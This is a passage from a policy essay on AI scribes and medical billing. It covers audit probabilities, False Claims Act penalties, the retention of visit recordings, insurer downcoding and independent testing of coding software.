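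The stricter standard also works only if the payer knows what exaggeration costs. Suppose AI cuts the cost to $20 a point for hospital groups, while it stays at $100 for small practices. The payer would have to set the standard at 100 to keep out the hospital groups' undeserving patients, and small practices could then afford to reach it only for patients who were already above 90.

If exaggeration cost everyone $10 a point, no standard on the scale would be strict enough, because a hospital could raise a patient from 49 to 100 for $510. The best test would remove the temptation by giving a patient honestly recorded at 49 a 49 percent chance of the extra payment. If exaggeration became cheaper, the test would also have to turn down some deserving patients at random. Hospitals and taxpayers seem unlikely to accept either rule.

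Testing the same claimant repeatedly has limits too. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies a tester that keeps someone on probation, much as Cigna keeps some doctors in its review program. It finds that the need to deter manipulation limits how intensively the tester can test. A tester that can commit in advance does best by keeping the test constant, even when it is nearly certain of the answer.

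Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detecting falsification helps most when falsification is cheap. If falsification costs nothing, a test can produce useful information only if falsification can be detected. So if AI makes persuasive notes nearly free to write, payers will need evidence from outside the notes.

### Evidence that neither side writes

Some of that evidence already exists. A blood test can confirm anemia, and pharmacy data can show that Carla collected her blood pressure tablets. Such data limit what the claimant can invent, as third-party reports do in tax. However, a hospital may own the laboratory and can order extra tests in search of a diagnosis that pays. Neither source shows whether Carla's doctor dealt with her blood pressure.

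Recording medical visits could reduce the gain from distorting the notes. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared video recordings of 49 visits at Veterans Affairs clinics with the doctors' and nurses' notes. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the reviewers expected to find in the transcript but couldn't. Only 15 notes fully covered the medical problems that patients had raised. The clinics used no scribes, and the researchers suspect that templates caused many of the unsupported statements.

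Weiner and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which actors with hidden recorders made 105 visits to 36 physicians. The physicians' notes left out 455 findings and included 181 false ones. Comparing notes with recordings can therefore reveal omissions as well as false statements. The counts don't show how many errors would have changed a bill. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, a study of resident physicians, unsubstantiated examination findings were more common when they were less relevant to the patient's complaint.

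Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare a visit's audio with the signed note. The work seems manageable, since listening to 2 percent of 10,000 visits would take about 52 hours at the median visit length of 15.6 minutes cited by Weiner and colleagues. Software could do the first comparison, but an auditor should listen to some of the recordings it passes, in case it makes the same mistakes as the scribe.

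A log of what the software suggested and what the doctor changed would add something that a recording can't. It could show whether Carla's doctor wrote that her blood pressure was stable or accepted the line from a draft. Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, recommend that hospitals keep AI drafts, edits, sign-offs and links to the supporting evidence, and record which version of the software was in use. Reviewers would sample finished records and calculate

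unsupported-statement rate = unsupported statements / (supported + unsupported statements).

If 80 statements had support, 10 had none and reviewers couldn't decide about another 10, the rate of unsupported statements would be 10/90, or about 11 percent. Reviewers would report the undecided statements separately. After a sustained rise in the rate, the hospital would investigate the software or pause its use.

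Smith and Judeh haven't tested the proposal, and the paper's affiliations include Accuity, a documentation company that could benefit from more review work. But they set a fair test, saying the effort should go elsewhere if a pilot neither produces more justified questions about documentation before billing nor reduces later corrections and denials. They also think sampling after the fact may be enough for simple, predictable work.

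Logs can also encourage people to click "approve" without checking. Dai and colleagues propose disabling automatic acceptance and making doctors actively review diagnoses and billing elements, but a tired doctor can still approve each one unread. Smith and Judeh suggest periodically giving reviewers standard cases with and without AI help, to check that they can still find errors themselves.

### Who keeps the recording, and for how long?

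If only the clinic's vendor has the recording, the clinic may be able to get rid of an inconvenient one. A payer could treat a missing recording like a missing note and deny the claim. But patients must be free to refuse recording, and a clinic could encourage them to refuse whenever it planned to bill aggressively. An independent custodian could hold the files and count refusals, so auditors could look into clinics with unusually high counts.

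GAO warns of data breaches and notes that vendors keep data for different lengths of time and that patients may not always know they are being recorded. *Lost in transcription*, a study of surgical ward rounds, limited such risks by recording only patients and staff who consented, letting only the investigators watch the videos, and removing identities from the transcripts.

Deleting recordings quickly protects privacy but can destroy evidence before anyone needs it. In a March letter to CMS, the American Hospital Association (2026) notes that hospitals and doctors generally have 12 months after a service to file a Medicare claim. If a vendor deleted recordings after 30 days, the claim could be filed most of a year after the deletion.

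One compromise would be to pick 2 percent of visits at random after the doctor has signed the note, keep those recordings until the audit, and delete the rest. The doctor couldn't know in advance which notes an auditor would check. But Dan's doctor might lose the recording that would have won an appeal. Doctors would therefore need a way to keep a recording, with the patient's permission, when they expected a dispute.

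People may also behave differently because they are being recorded. *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice* notes that physicians may do better work when they know they are being observed. Carla's doctor might really check her blood pressure treatment, which would be welcome, or might say "your blood pressure looks fine on those tablets" just to support level 4. An auditor would need a rule about what counts as evaluating an illness, such as taking a reading, asking about side effects or considering a change of dose. Without one, audits would favor doctors who narrate their visits over those who examine patients quietly.

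### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a false claim brings in an extra G. An auditor checks it with probability p and, if it is checked, finds the error with probability d. The claimant then returns G and pays a penalty P. The claimant keeps G with probability 1 − pd and pays P with probability pd, so the false claim loses money on average if

pdP > (1 − pd)G, or P > G(1 − pd)/(pd).

With G = $50, p = 2 percent and d = 80 percent, pd is 0.016 and P must exceed $3,075. The table shows how the minimum P changes when G stays at $50.

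| Situation | p | d | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 80% | $3,075 |
| Five times as many audits | 10% | 80% | $575 |
| Auditors see only a note that supports the false claim | 2% | 5% | $49,950 |
| Auditors apply a sample's error rate to all the clinic's claims | in effect 100% | 80% | $12.50 |

Better evidence therefore reduces the penalty needed to deter distortion. If a recording raised d from 5 to 80 percent, the necessary penalty would fall by more than nine-tenths. The last row assumes the clinic is sure that auditors will sample its claims.

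The federal False Claims Act already allows penalties well above $3,075. The range rose in July 2025 to between $14,308 and $28,619 per claim, according to Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025). ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026) gives the same range and adds that violators owe at least three times the government's damages. For a $50 overpayment, a violator would owe at least $14,458, which is $14,408 more than repaying the money.

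That is enough to deter the false claim in the first row if the government can establish liability in at least 22 percent of the cases where auditors find an error. Even the maximum penalty wouldn't deter the one in the third row. A prosecutor is unlikely to pursue a single $50 visit, so the act mostly threatens clinics that repeat the same false claim many times.

Courts may also limit very large penalties. For a $50 overpayment, the minimum penalty is about 95 times the tripled damages. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, describes two verdicts in which the per-claim penalties were disproportionately high compared with the tripled damages. The defendants are appealing, partly because they consider the penalties excessive.

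Large penalties for honest mistakes would distort the record in the other direction. Suppose a doctor is 80 percent sure that a visit is level 4, and the minimum penalty applied to every error that auditors found, whether or not the doctor knew about it. With the audit and detection rates from the first row, a wrong level 4 claim would cost $231 on average, so a 20 percent chance of error would cost about $46. That is more than the extra $40.42 that level 4 pays, so the doctor would do better to bill level 3, even though level 4 is probably right.

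Education may reduce some errors without this side effect. In *Healthcare Provider Feedback Improves Outpatient E/M Billing and Coding in Otolaryngology Clinics*, reviewers audited 176 visits over a year and emailed feedback to the clinicians. The share of codes that needed correction fell from 60 to 30 percent. There seems to have been no comparison group, so the clinicians might have improved anyway as they got used to the new coding rules. Feedback also can't be expected to stop a clinic that knowingly benefits from its errors.

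### When software proposed the code

The False Claims Act applies to people who knowingly present false claims or cause others to present them, according to an overview on JD Supra. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud. So a doctor can't escape liability just by pointing out that software suggested the billing code.

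It may be hard to tell carelessness from recklessness. If Carla's doctor missed one wrong line in a long draft, that would look like an ordinary mistake. The case for recklessness would be much stronger if the doctor approved hundreds of diagnoses in under a second each, or if the clinic kept using a tool after its own audit found many false codes. The log of suggestions and edits would be the main evidence.

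This gives clinics a reason not to audit their scribes, because a clinic that never does so has no report showing that it knew about the errors. A duty to keep logs and check a random sample would remove that advantage, especially if clinics that reported their own errors and repaid the money faced lower penalties.

A vendor could also be liable for causing false claims, for example if it sold an update that it knew added unsupported diagnoses. Smith and Judeh would make vendors responsible for describing their tools accurately, announcing new versions and reporting defects, while hospitals would decide where to use the tools and when to stop. Smith and Judeh also want separate rules for software that assigns codes without a human coder, because it may remove the last routine check before billing.

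Replacing human coders with software may also remove potential witnesses. A coder who sees a suspicious pattern can report it, and JD Supra reports that more than 77 percent of the money from federal False Claims Act judgments and settlements in fiscal 2025 came from cases that whistleblowers started. If fewer people are in a position to notice such patterns, that is another reason to keep logs that an outsider can read.

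### The same rules for insurers

An insurer that wrongly lowers Dan's visit from level 4 to level 3 gains $40.42 and usually risks only having to pay it back. If doctors contest 12 percent of wrong cuts and win 80 percent of those disputes, the insurer repays 9.6 percent of the money. By the same penalty formula, wrong cuts would become unprofitable only if the insurer also paid a penalty of more than about $381 for each cut overturned.

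Such a penalty would also make insurers more reluctant to correct Carla's visit, and they might fight each appeal harder because losing would cost more. If the insurer paid the penalty to the doctor, clinics would have a reason to file weak appeals. Auditing a random sample of an insurer's cuts, whether or not anyone appealed, would raise the chance of detection, so the penalty could be smaller.

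Each side wants the other to be more open. The American Hospital Association cites a survey of insurers in 16 states, in which only 23 percent of plans told providers how and when they used AI. It wants insurers to disclose every task that AI performs, publish their coverage criteria, and have a qualified clinician independently review any denial on clinical grounds. It also wants CMS to stop insurers from systematically lowering payments. The Missouri and Indiana bills target downcoding by AI.

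The association asks the government to support standards for vendors of hospitals' coding tools, including routine checks against coding guidelines, sources for each suggestion, and an audit trail of the clinical evidence behind every recommended code. These are good proposals, and insurers could follow the same rules when their software recommends a cut. But the association demands a full account of insurers' AI without offering them the same for hospitals' AI. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association wants "clear expectations" for hospitals that use AI, and its announcement doesn't mention insurers' own tools.

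Hospitals also object to blanket checks. CMS has been reviewing every claim from some rehabilitation hospitals, and the American Hospital Association says that more than two years of these reviews have produced no fraud prosecutions or referrals, while reviewers approve a very high share of claims. The reviews burden honest hospitals, but hospitals that expect a review may stop submitting bad claims, just as they stopped admitting some patients when they faced recovery audits. Reviewing a random sample would deter some of the same claims with much less paperwork.

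In Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Allison Oakes of Trilliant Health suggests auditing how scribes work and whether they need better tuning. Trilliant, whose main customers are hospitals and health systems, takes the view that scribes mostly correct undercoding, and such an audit could test this. It could also cover insurers' review software.

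An independent tester could collect recorded visits, with patients' consent, and have a panel of coders agree on the correct billing level for each. The tester would run the recordings through clinics' scribes and coding tools, run the resulting claims through insurers' software, and then publish how often each product raised or lowered a correct level. Vendors would also have to disclose whether they trained a product to increase payment or savings, or only to match the correct level.

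The tester should keep its recordings secret and replace them regularly, or vendors will tune their products to pass the test. Insurers could likewise make their choice of claims to audit unpredictable. But doctors should be able to see the rules that make a visit level 4, and insurers should have to apply those same rules when they downgrade a visit.
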